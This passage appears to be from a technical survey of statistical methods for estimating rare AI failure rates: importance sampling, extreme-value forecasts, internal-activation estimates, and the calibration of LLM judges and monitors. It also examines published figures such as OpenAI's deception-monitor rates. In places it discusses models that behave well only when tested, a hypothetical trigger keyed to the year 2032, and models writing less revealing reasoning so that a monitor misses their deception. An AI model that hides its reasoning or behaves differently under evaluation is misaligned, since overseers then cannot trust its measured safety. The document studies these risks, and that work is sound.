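Yang and colleagues automate the search for a good test distribution. For a fixed user request, they estimate how often the random choice of tokens leads to a given event. Their proposal model, which generates the test outputs, is a copy of the original with slightly altered parameters. In each of 300 training rounds, the copy writes 128 outputs. The algorithm then adjusts the copy's parameters to raise a smooth score that guides it towards the event, minus a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities. The penalty grows when the importance weights become too uneven. An output's importance weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy, and both probabilities can be computed exactly. After training, the copy writes fresh outputs, and each one that contains the event is counted by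 its weight.

Most of the events were simple, such as a particular token appearing somewhere in the output. At every step, the original model assigns a probability to that token coming next, so the researchers could find the event's true probability without waiting for it to occur. They tested GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion.

The error measure is the 95th percentile of the logarithmic error over repeated estimates. A value of 1 means 95% of estimates fall within a factor of ten of the truth. The table shows what was needed to reach that standard with GPT-2 Small.

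| Event | Probability | Outputs needed, plain sampling | Outputs needed after training | Total computing cost compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, in 50 tokens of text | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 92 million | 1,103 | about 950 times cheaper |
| Three tokens in order, in 10 tokens | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times cheaper |
| Three tokens in any order, in 10 tokens | 1 in 270,000 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times cheaper |
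| Three common tokens in order, in 10 tokens | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 59 times more expensive |

The plain-sampling figures are almost exactly 3/θ because an estimate within a factor of ten cannot be zero, and a sample needs to be about that large to have a 95% chance of containing the event. Training uses the same share of the budget however common the event is, so the method is wasteful for events that plain sampling can find.

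A factor of ten is a loose standard, and a tighter one would save fewer outputs. The events are also unusually convenient, because a token's own probability is a natural score to train on. It is much less obvious what score would lead a model towards deleting a database. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring a necessary step, such as issuing the delete command, and report from preliminary experiments that errors grow as the score fits the event less well. For harmful outputs with a probability of about one in 10,000, they cite work by Angell and colleagues that used a different kind of modified model and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. That saving may be a better guide to what a company could expect with realistic failures, although the harmful outputs were also far less rare than the token events.

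### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Another approach uses requests that have not yet produced a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a request's elicitation probability, the share of outputs that would show the behavior if the model answered that request repeatedly. These probabilities show which requests are more likely to produce a failure than others, even when a single output from each shows none. The failure rate is the average elicitation probability over all requests.

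Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds. It serves as a forecast for the riskiest of n requests. Extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, suggests that for large n

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

for some constants C and k. Jones and colleagues fit the two constants to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small evaluation set and extend the curve to larger n.

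Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests have an elicitation probability above 10^-6, and one of those 10 has a probability above 10^-4. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the fitted law, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest of 10,000 requests should then fail about 0.2% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7% of the time.

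For the main tests, a language model wrote requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The baseline fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities, not just the ten highest.

| Forecast | Requests evaluated | Requests forecast | Average error in powers of ten | Same, for the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
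| Share of requests above a set elicitation probability | 100 to 1,000 | up to 100,000 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one bad output | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts' average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. A minority of very bad forecasts accounts for much of this, since 72% were within a factor of ten. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and these were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

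Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which the researchers could read directly from the model. In a smaller test, they sampled 100 outputs, or 500 for some substances, for each of 10,000 requests and checked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. The average error for the highest probability was 0.17 powers of ten, probably in part because these probabilities were much larger and left less room for error. Grading 100 outputs for each of 10,000 requests would use up the company's budget of a million cheap grades. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on requests that are clearly not among the riskiest.

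They also acknowledge that a fit to ten points is sensitive to which requests are in the evaluation set. They tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude, not the jump from thousands of requests to billions. They assumed that future requests come from the same distribution as the evaluated ones, but people trying to misuse a model will break this assumption by changing their requests when the first ones fail.

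### Estimating from a model's internals

All of these methods depend on finding a request that causes the failure, or nearly does. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives an example where that might be impossible. A model behaves well until it concludes from the documents it reads that the year is 2032, and it detects fake documents too well for any tester to fool it. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* instead proposes calculating the probability of failure from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. The task is known as low-probability estimation.

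Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which can be calculated without finding an input that activates them all. The Alignment Research Center also argues that such an estimate could expose a model that deliberately behaves well in tests. The model would occasionally mistake a test for real use, which would raise its estimated probability of catastrophe well above an honest model's, even if no tester ever saw the mistake.

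The weak point is the assumption of independence. If a common cause activates the other 19 features in one of every 1,000 cases where the first is active, the probability that all 20 are active is 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻⁴⁰.

Wu and Hilton, who worked at the center, tested the idea on transformers (the standard design for language models) with one, two and four layers. They drew each token of the input independently from one of eight distributions and estimated how often the model's top choice for the next token would be a particular one. The chosen tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, while the reference values came from 4.3 billion runs. (For the rarest tokens, even that many runs yield only about four hits, so the reference values are themselves rough.)

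The main method that uses the model's internals splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turns about 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The method beat plain sampling but lost to two forms of importance sampling that used the model's gradients to find inputs more likely to produce the rare output. This ranking is based on scores computed after a fitted curve had adjusted the estimates so that none were zero.

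Parulekar and Liu point out that uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, and they found that the pairing method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Their alternative reaches the event in stages, just as a one-in-a-million probability can be estimated as the product of six one-in-ten probabilities. It uses activations drawn from a fitted distribution, so its accuracy depends on that fit. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it beat the pairing method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, the pairing method could do better because that loss penalizes overestimates only lightly.

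These methods have substantial limits. Wu and Hilton note that single tokens are easy to filter out, while the behaviors people worry about involve long outputs or actions in the world. The Alignment Research Center concedes that its methods had not surpassed importance sampling and that it does not know how to build an adequate catastrophe detector. Hilton said in October 2025 that methods based on searching for inputs were still ahead and that the team had moved to theoretical work on simpler networks. He and Wu make the theoretical case with SHA-256, a scrambling function whose output looks random. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but one can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random.

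### False alarms and unknown kinds of failure

With a 1% false positive rate, the judge raises about 10,000 false alarms for every real case of a one-in-a-million failure, so only about one flag in 11,000 is correct. Importance sampling raises this share. If the only failures are those on disk-space requests, the judge would catch about 45 of the 50 in the test set and raise about 100 false alarms, so nearly a third of its flags would be correct. Experts could review all of the roughly 145 flags, plus some passed transcripts to check for misses.

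The reviews are still essential. If the company applied the importance weights to the raw flags, the 50 or so false alarms on ordinary requests would each have a weight of 2, and the estimate would be 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. The weights correct only for how the test requests were chosen, so the result would be the rate at which the judge would flag real traffic.

The other methods have the same weakness. If nobody checks the judge, a harmless request that it misreads every time would appear to have an elicitation probability of 100%, and the ten highest values could all be the judge's mistakes. Yang and colleagues can train on a score that is too broad because they later discard the outputs that don't meet an exact definition of the event. If the judge decided which outputs qualified, training would probably fill the copy's outputs with whatever the judge wrongly flags. An estimate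 from a model's internals would also include the catastrophe detector's false alarms, and Wu and Hilton note that the definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that a model could never meet it by accident.

Confirming the failures that a search finds doesn't reveal the kinds it never produces. If the company tested only disk-space requests, it would find about 100 failures and report a rate of one in a million with a relative standard error of 10%, even if failures on other requests doubled the true rate. Reweighting the results can't correct for kinds of requests that the test leaves out. A random sample of real conversations includes every kind in proportion, but 10,000 labels without a failure only show that the total failure rate is probably below 0.03%. The company could therefore report a fairly precise rate for the failure it knows how to provoke, but only an upper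 bound 300 times as high for all the others together.

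## Testing a limit or comparing two systems

Many decisions require only a comparison or a check against a limit, not an estimate of the failure rate. Before the company replaces one version of its assistant with another, it needs to know whether the new one fails more often. A customer may ask only for evidence that the failure rate is below some limit. The company can use the same grades and labels to answer both questions, but the best split of the budget changes, and different errors by the judge matter.

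### False alarms that cancel

Suppose failures rise from 0.1% in version A to 0.2% in version B, and the company spends its standing budget on each version. If the judge has the same sensitivity s and false positive rate f on both, the false alarms cancel when the company subtracts one flagged rate from the other:

$$q_B - q_A = J\,(\theta_B - \theta_A)$$

The flagged rates are 1.089% and 1.178%, so they differ by 0.089 percentage points, or 0.89 times the true rise. With a million grades per side, the standard error of that difference is 0.015 points, so the difference is about 6 standard errors from zero. With 10,000 accurate labels per side, the expected difference is 0.1 points with a standard error of 0.055. That is 1.8 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual 1.96 for significance.

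Estimating the rise hardly requires calibrating the judge. A small error in f would ruin the estimate of a single rate but would barely change the estimate of the rise. Even if the company knew only that s is between 80% and 100%, it could tell that the rise is between 0.090 and 0.113 points, apart from sampling error.

Running both versions on the same requests can make the comparison even more precise. Some requests probably provoke a false alarm from both versions, and these cancel out when the versions are compared request by request. If half of the false alarms fell on the same requests in both versions, the change would be about 8 standard errors from zero instead of 6. Fiedler recommends keeping this pairing when calculating the uncertainty.

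### When the judge changes between versions

This assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both versions. A rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 1.09% would look the same as a doubling of failures, and version B might cause that rise by writing in a style that the judge misgrades slightly more often. With a million grades, the change would again be 6 standard errors from zero, and the company would reject a version that is no worse than the old one.

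Measuring the change in f directly is not feasible. The company would need about 220,000 random labels on each version to estimate it with a standard error of 0.03 points, which is a third of the shift that matters.

Labeling some of the flags uses much less of the budget. Real failures make up 8.3% of version A's flags. They would make up 15.3% of version B's if failures had doubled, but only 7.6% if the judge had started flagging more readily. Labeling 500 flags from each version takes 5% of the combined budget, and a real doubling would show up as a difference of about 3.5 standard errors between the two percentages.

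The company could go further and label every flag. The table compares four ways of spending the budget when failures really double.

| Spending on each version | Expected difference (points) | Standard error (points) | Standard errors from zero | What must be equal for both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 accurate labels | 0.100 | 0.055 | 1.8 | nothing |
| 1,000,000 cheap grades | 0.089 | 0.015 | 5.9 | s and f |
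| Grades, plus labels on every flag and about 5% of passes | 0.100 | 0.025 | 4.0 | nothing |
| Grades, plus labels on every flag | 0.090 | 0.008 | 11.8 | s |

Labeling only the flagged transcripts leaves out the failures that the judge misses, but in a comparison this lowers both rates by the same factor. Removing the false alarms also removes nearly all the noise. The company can therefore grade about 460,000 to 480,000 transcripts from each version and compare about 430 confirmed failures in one version with about 830 in the other.

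The remaining risk is a change in the judge's sensitivity, which is more likely to hide an increase in failures than to create a large false one. If the judge caught 90% of version A's failures, catching all of version B's would raise the confirmed count by only a ninth, so a doubling would have to come mostly from a real increase in failures. A lower or unchanged count is less reliable evidence. If failures doubled but the judge caught only 45% of them, because version B fails in unfamiliar ways, the confirmed count would stay the same. A company that wants to claim that the new version is no worse should therefore also label some of the transcripts that the judge passed.

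### Calibration shared between models

When failures are common, evaluators often correct the judge's grades for its errors. They can do this with fewer labels by measuring the judge's error rates on one model and reusing them for others. Fiedler simulated what happens when the error rates differ between models. He compared two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points, using a judge that was equally good at recognizing right and wrong answers.

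In one set of simulations, the judge's J was 0.05 higher for one model than for the other, and the overall level of J varied. The shared Rogan–Gladen correction's intervals contained the true gap too rarely, even at moderate values of J, and the problem got worse as J fell. In another set, J was 0.3 for the first model and equal or higher for the second. When J was 0.3 for both, raw grades would shrink the 5-point gap to 1.5 points. Once J differed by 0.3, however, the shared correction had a larger bias than the raw grades, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed comparatively stable throughout.

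Reusing labels with PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem either. Since the raw gap is J times the true gap, any method that recovers the true gap from grades and shared error rates has to divide by J. Fiedler shows that PPI++ then becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction.

He also compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with known answers. He used a random third of the questions for calibration. The shared correction used labels only on Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were the existing model and Gemma 3 a challenger with no labeling budget. PPI++ used the same number of labels, split between the two models. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

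| Subject and judge | True gap | Raw grades | Shared correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |
| Math, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |
| Math, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) |
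| Law, Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 (−7.1 to 37.4) | +1.1 (−7.7 to 10.3) |
| Law, Gemma 4 31B | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 (−17.7 to 1.1) | +1.0 (−7.6 to 9.6) |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 (12.2 to 31.9) | +4.4 (−4.9 to 13.3) |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 31B | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 (−4.6 to 10.8) | +5.5 (−3.9 to 14.8) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but both the raw grades and the shared correction put it well behind, with intervals that excluded zero. The correction made the error worse. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and 60.5% of its wrong ones. It accepted 69.9% of Gemma 3's answers overall. By Qwen's error rates, a score that low means that most of the answers are wrong:

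$$\frac{69.9 - 60.5}{98.8 - 60.5} \approx 24\%$$

Gemma 3's true accuracy was 76.6%. The judge accepted only 74.6% of its correct answers, and the correction wrongly counted the judge's harshness as lower accuracy. About 46 of the 52 points of error came from the mismatch between the two models' error rates, according to Fiedler's formula for the bias.

PPI++ got the direction right in biology but overstated the gap by about 10 points. Fiedler takes this as a sign that no estimator is safe with such a poor judge. An unlucky sample seems a more likely explanation, because PPI++ gives a poor judge little weight and both biology estimates use the same third of the questions. In the other subjects, the PPI++ intervals contained the true gap, but its intervals in all subjects were 14 to 19 points wide, far too wide to rank two models this close together.

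Some of the raw gaps were accurate only by luck. In law, Mistral Large overstated both models' accuracy by 39 points, but the raw gap was off by only 0.1 points. With J at about 0.16, a stable judge would have shrunk the gap to 0.4 points.

### Checking the judge on both models

Fiedler proposes that evaluators report two diagnostics before anyone trusts a corrected comparison: J for each model and the difference in J between the models, each with an interval. The models should not share calibration if the interval for the difference excludes zero, and sharing may still be unsafe if it includes zero.

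His own results bear out that caution. The interval for the difference included zero in six of the eight comparisons (all but the two in biology), and in four of those six the shared correction's interval still missed the true gap. Part of the trouble is that J combines two error rates. In the notation for failures, applying error rates measured on model B to model A gives a bias of

$$\frac{\theta_A\,(s_A - s_B) + (1-\theta_A)(f_A - f_B)}{J_B}$$

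If s and f both rise by one point, J doesn't change, but the estimate is off by 1/J points. Comparing the two error rates separately would have flagged two of the four failed comparisons. In engineering, for example, Mistral Large rejected 79.6% of Qwen's wrong answers but only 63.7% of Gemma 3's, and the interval for that difference clearly excluded zero.

For a rare failure, the difference in J is almost useless as a warning, because the 0.09-point shift in f that looks like a doubling of the company's failures changes J by only 0.0009.

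The check also uses up most of the labels that sharing would save. Separate calibration takes twice as many labels as shared calibration, but checking whether sharing is justified requires labels on both models. Fiedler notes that sharing saves labels only after an evaluator has established that a judge is stable across a set of models. When the diagnostics look bad, he advises making a weaker claim.

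### Testing whether the rate is below a limit

Suppose the company has to show that its failure rate is below a limit α of 0.2%. The usual test assumes that the rate is at or above the limit, and certifies the system only if the data would be surprising in that case. The tester sets the chance of certifying a system that is exactly at the limit, usually to 5%. A good test also has high power, meaning it usually certifies a system that is below the limit.

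With 10,000 accurate labels, a system at the limit would produce 20 failures on average. It would produce 12 or fewer about 4% of the time, so the company passes if the experts find at most 12. At the system's true failure rate of 0.1%, the company has a 79% chance of passing.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, run the test on cheap grades instead. Since the flagged rate rises steadily with the failure rate, a limit on one translates into a limit on the other:

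$$\alpha' = f + (s-f)\,\alpha$$

For the company, α′ is 1.178% and the flagged rate is 1.089%. If the company knew s and f exactly, a million grades would almost certainly show that the flagged rate is below α′.

In practice the company has to estimate s and f from accurate labels, so the translated limit is itself uncertain. The procedure allows for this by demanding a larger margin. With N grades, n₁ labeled failures and n₀ labeled good transcripts, it certifies the system only if the flagged rate is below

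$$\alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{N} + \frac{\alpha^2 s(1-s)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}}$$

where 1.645 is the multiplier for a 5% risk. Fewer calibration labels mean a larger margin, which keeps the risk of certifying a bad system near 5% but makes a good system harder to certify.

Under Feng and colleagues' theorem, the risk can exceed 5% by an amount that vanishes only as the numbers of grades, labeled failures and labeled good items all grow, although they describe this protection as holding in finite samples. With 5,000 random labels, the company would have about five labeled failures. Feng and colleagues list rare failures among the cases where their approximation may break down, and suggest exact intervals as a remedy.

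Having to estimate s and f can make a test much less likely to certify a system that meets the limit, even when failures are common. Suppose the limit is 25%, the true rate is 20%, and the judge is right 90% of the time on both failures and good items. By the large-sample formulas, a test with 100 labels and 10,000 grades has a 37% chance of certifying the system, compared with 30% for the 100 labels alone. If the tester knew s and f exactly, a test with the same grades would certify the system practically every time. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap" and prove that the test with known error rates is always more powerful when the number of grades is large.

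They also prove when the judge helps. With plenty of grades, their test has more power than the labels alone if and only if

$$J^2 > \frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}\left[\frac{\alpha^2 s(1-s)}{\theta} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2 f(1-f)}{1-\theta}\right]$$

In the example with a 25% limit, a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of item has to be right more than about 89% of the time. The company's judge falls far short of the condition, since J² is 0.79 and the right-hand side is about 10. To meet it, the judge's false positive rate would have to fall below about 0.045%. If the company spent half its budget on 5,000 calibration labels and half on grades, the procedure would lead to certification only about 15% of the time, compared with 44% for counting failures among the same 5,000 labels.

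In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, the procedure had more power than a test using labels alone when the judge was good and the system under test was weak. Tests based on PPI usually had even more power. Feng and colleagues accept the lower power because their procedure gives explicit estimates of s and f, which help in choosing a judge. They warn against choosing the judge on the same labels that the test uses, because this raises the risk of certifying a bad system.

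Choosing which transcripts to label helps the company less when it tests a limit than when it compares two systems. If it labeled every flagged transcript and about 5% of the passed ones, and used exact bounds for both groups, it would pass the limit test about 84% of the time, compared with 79% if it chose transcripts at random. The gain is small because both designs must rule out a large number of missed failures, and both involve labeling a similar number of passed transcripts.

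### Judges with known bounds on their errors

A company that doesn't know s and f exactly may still be able to bound them, perhaps from earlier evaluations with the same judge. *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) builds such bounds into the estimate.

Their method searches for the values of θ, s and f that make all the observed counts together most likely, while keeping s and f within their bounds. A labeled transcript is a caught failure with probability θs, a missed failure with probability θ(1−s), a false alarm with probability (1−θ)f and a correct pass with probability (1−θ)(1−f). A transcript with only a grade is flagged with probability q.

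If the bounds exclude nothing, the estimate performs almost exactly like PPI++. If they fix s and f at their true values, the variance in large samples is

$$\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n + N\rho^2}$$

so each grade again counts as ρ² of a label. With 5,000 labels and 500,000 grades, the company's standard error would fall from 0.043 to 0.015 points. Bounds that are informative but not exact give something in between.

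Shen and colleagues tested the method with 50 labels and 10,000 grades on a small model's mistakes in classifying toxic comments. It had a lower mean squared error than labels alone, Rogan–Gladen or PPI++. Its error was still lower when they took the center of the bounds from a hate speech dataset, where the same judge had a sensitivity of 94.8% instead of 93.9% and a false positive rate of 6.3% instead of 5.3%. When they estimated the bounds from the same labels rather than from outside evidence, the mean squared error fell by at most about 9%, or about 30% when they also grouped items by the judge's confidence. A smaller gain is expected because such bounds add no new information about the judge.

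Wrong bounds can make the estimate worse than PPI++. In the simulations this happened when the bounds were tight and centered far from the truth, while looser bounds were safer but reduced the variance less. Shen and colleagues also analyze the extreme case in which the user fixes s and f at wrong values. If the assumed values are too high by small amounts δₛ and δ_f, the bias is approximately

$$-\frac{\theta\,\delta_s + (1-\theta)\,\delta_f}{J}\times\frac{N\rho^2}{n+N\rho^2}$$

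Collecting more labels and grades in the same proportion reduces the variance but leaves this bias unchanged. Fixing s and f therefore works best when labels are scarce. With enough data, an estimate that also fits s and f to the data becomes more accurate.

When failures are rare, nearly all of the danger comes from assuming the wrong f. With the company's 5,000 labels and 500,000 grades, assuming a sensitivity ten points too high lowers the estimate by only about 0.01 points, but the assumed f must be within about 0.04 points of the true value for the method to beat PPI++. The one-point difference between the toxic-comment and hate-speech data did little harm there, but one point is ten times the company's failure rate.

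Bounds can sometimes settle a question about a limit without any new labels. Since the judge flags at least sθ of all transcripts, the failure rate can't exceed q/s. If the company is sure that its judge catches at least half of all failures, the flagged rate of 1.089% implies that fewer than about 2.2% of transcripts are failures, which is enough to meet a limit of 3%. To show with bounds that it meets the limit of 0.2%, the company would have to be sure that s is at least 90% and f is at least 0.91%. Just to have a 50% chance of establishing that bound on f, it would need about 34,000 random labels, more than three times its budget.

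## Measuring failure rates in deployed systems

The image-sharing platform Pinterest has used these methods on live traffic every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in detail. The system measures what users post, not AI output. AI developers have published some rates of rare failures in their own traffic, but with much less information about their judges' errors.

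### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to posts breaking a given policy, so each post counts in proportion to its views.

Pinterest's system uses risk scores from the company's existing safety models only to choose which posts to sample. A language model then labels the sampled posts for about 95% less than human review would cost, and people check some of its labels. The language model therefore does most of the labeling that experts would otherwise do, and its errors directly affect the estimate.

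Each post's chance of selection is proportional to

$$\text{views}\times(\text{score}^{\gamma}+\epsilon)$$

where γ controls how strongly the sample favors risky posts and ε is a small constant that gives every post some chance. Posts without a score usually get the day's median. In production γ is 1, so a post with a score of 0.5 is about 50 times as likely to enter the sample as an equally popular post with a score of 0.01. The inverse-probability weights undo this. Once the analysts multiply by views and divide by the chance of selection, the views cancel, and each sampled post counts in proportion to one divided by its score.

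Over a year of daily runs, this method found 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations per label in three policy areas as sampling by views alone. The savings in labels differ from these ratios because the violations it finds have unequal weights. In a simulation with 300,000 posts, of which 0.5% broke the rules, and 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Sampling by views alone would need about 3.4 times as many labels to get an interval that narrow.

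Raising γ to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%, but a γ of 4 made it 2.9 times wider than a γ of 1. That is about 1.6 times as wide as an interval computed without the scores, even though a fifth of the sampled posts were violations. At a γ of 4, a violation with a score of 0.1 counts about 10,000 times as much as one with a score of 1, so a few low-scoring violations determine the result. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that yields enough violations.

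Pinterest also simulated outdated risk scores. The estimates stayed unbiased, but the intervals were 63% wider when the scores were badly degraded. The effective sample size barely changed, so anyone watching only that figure would have missed the problem. The number of violations in the sample fell by more than half, which is why Pinterest tracks that count too.

### Checking the language model's labels

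Before Pinterest launches a measurement, the language model's labels have to agree closely enough with the majority vote of three human reviewers and with policy experts' labels on a set of posts. After the launch, people check a random part of each day's sample, drawn with the same known probabilities, so that analysts can weight the model's error rates by views. If the model wrongly flagged one good post in 1,000, but those posts had ten times the average number of views, the false positive rate weighted by views would be 1%, not 0.1%.

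Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model and the human reviewers approaches the smallest change the system is meant to detect.

The first of these triggers takes only a few hundred human checks of flagged posts to test, even for a rare violation. When a violation is rare, f divided by the measured rate is almost exactly the share of flagged views that are false alarms, so the rule amounts to correcting the figure once more than one flagged view in ten is wrong. Estimating f from good posts instead would take tens of thousands of human checks at a measured rate of 0.1%, because the f to detect would be 0.01%.

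When the measured rate jumps, Pinterest relabels the same posts and sends the violations that most influence the estimate to experts. Dobi and colleagues reason that a sudden rise is suspect because labeling errors push a rare rate upwards. A sudden fall is just as suspect. If the model's sensitivity dropped from 90% to 80%, the measured rate would fall by up to 11% and look like an improvement, and reviewing flagged posts would not reveal the cause.

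### How small a change Pinterest can detect

Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day for each policy area and compares seven-day averages. The smallest changes it can detect with 80% probability are 5.0%, 6.0% and 6.5% of the usual rate in the three areas. A 5% increase would raise a rate of 0.1% to 0.105%. If every violation counted equally, detecting a change that small would take about 900 violations a day. The company's best design finds about 130 failures with its whole budget, so two such measurements would reliably detect only a change of more than 50%.

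These figures assume that errors on different days are independent, but a language model that mislabels a popular type of post will do so all week. If the errors on any two days of a week had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the weekly average would quadruple and the smallest detectable change would double. Dobi and colleagues call their formula a best case and check it against past data.

They also report that in many policy areas, labeling quality, especially on ambiguous cases, and shifts in the topics people view move the rate from day to day more than sampling error does. Labeling more posts doesn't help when labeling quality is the limit, so they recommend improving the prompt and paying for targeted human checks instead. They base this on their experience running the system and don't give a numerical breakdown. But it fits the theory, because a change of 0.01 percentage points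 in the false positive rate changes a measured rate of 0.1% by a tenth.

### Reading a published failure rate

A developer that publishes the share of traffic its judge flags has published q, not θ. Readers can convert one into the other if they know the judge's sensitivity s and its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Correct flags make up a share q × precision of all items, and also a share sθ, so

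$$\theta = q\times\frac{\text{precision}}{s}$$

The raw rate from a classifier can be far off when its precision and sensitivity differ, but it is right if they are equal, even if both are poor. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) used a language model to sort conversations from four countries into "asking", "doing" and "expressing". In a sample that one of the researchers labeled by hand, the classifier's sensitivity for "expressing" was 78% and its precision only 35%, so it put 2.2 times as many conversations in that category as the researcher did.

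OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often an automated monitor flagged deception, meaning answers that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions, and how accurate the monitor was. The monitor read the reasoning that the models write before they answer, in a large set of conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. It flagged about 4.8% of answers from o3, an older model, and 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. On an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, the monitor had a precision of 81% and a sensitivity of 84%. Taken at face value, these figures imply true deception rates of 4.6% and 2.0%, close to the flagged rates.

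However, precision depends on how common deception is in the test data, so it may be different in real traffic. The false positive rate should carry over better, and one can calculate it from the two published figures by assuming what share of the dataset was deceptive. The table assumes that the monitor's sensitivity and false positive rate are the same in traffic as in the dataset.

| Deceptive share of the dataset | Implied false positive rate | True rate for o3 | True rate for gpt-5-thinking |
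|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 3.2% | about zero |

Developers often build test sets with many positive examples, because sensitivity is hard to estimate from only a few. If half of the dataset had been deceptive, the implied false positive rate would be about 20%. The rate in traffic cannot be that high, because the monitor flagged only 2.1% of answers there. The non-deceptive examples in the dataset would then have to be much harder to classify than ordinary conversations, and the published precision would be a poor estimate of precision in traffic.

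The improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking is better supported than either model's rate. It is about 3.2 or 3.3 points in every row, provided the monitor is equally good on both models. If gpt-5-thinking wrote less revealing reasoning, the monitor would miss more of its deceptions, and the improvement would look larger than it is. An evaluation OpenAI added to the card in April 2026 suggests otherwise, since it found gpt-5-thinking's reasoning easier to monitor than o3's on average. The figures also mix minor deceptions with serious ones.

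In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude might undermine people's judgment. The most common severe problem they found was "reality distortion potential", for example when Claude confirms a user's delusion. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened 1,499,397 random conversations from one week in December 2025 and kept 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated those from "none" to "severe". The conversations it rated severe for reality distortion potential made up 0.076% of the original sample, or about 1 in 1,300.

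About 1,140 conversations were rated as having severe reality distortion potential, so sampling error is small, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.072% to 0.080%. Errors by the judge, Opus, could be much larger. To validate it, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. But the published rate depends on telling "severe" from "moderate", and the 96% figure counts confusing the two as a success. Anthropic's summary puts moderate reality distortion potential at about 1 in 245 conversations, five times as common as severe. If Opus rated one in ten truly moderate conversations as severe, those mistakes alone would add 0.04 percentage points, more than half the published rate.

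Opus rated about 1% of the conversations it saw as severe on this scale, so a false positive rate of 1% would explain the whole figure. The validation set of fifty conversations is too small to rule this out. Even if Opus had produced no false positives in it, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be at least 6%. The set was also drawn from conversations that users had chosen to rate, with severe cases deliberately overrepresented. That is a sensible way to test whether the judge recognizes severe cases, but a poor way to estimate how often it raises false alarms in ordinary traffic.

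Cases lost in screening are a smaller concern. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, Haiku discarded 11.7% of those that Opus rated as having moderate or severe potential for distortion. Correcting for a loss of that size would raise the estimate only from 0.076% to 0.086%.

For the rarer cases in which users seemed to have acted on distorted beliefs, Sharma and colleagues validated the judge on a handful of positive examples. They argue that a judge prone to false alarms would have produced many spurious detections. When few conversations are flagged, the false positive rate must be low in absolute terms, since it can't be much higher than the flagged rate, but half or more of the flags could still be wrong. The judge flagged 0.048% of conversations for distorted beliefs that users had acted on, and a false positive rate of 0.024% would make half of those flags wrong.

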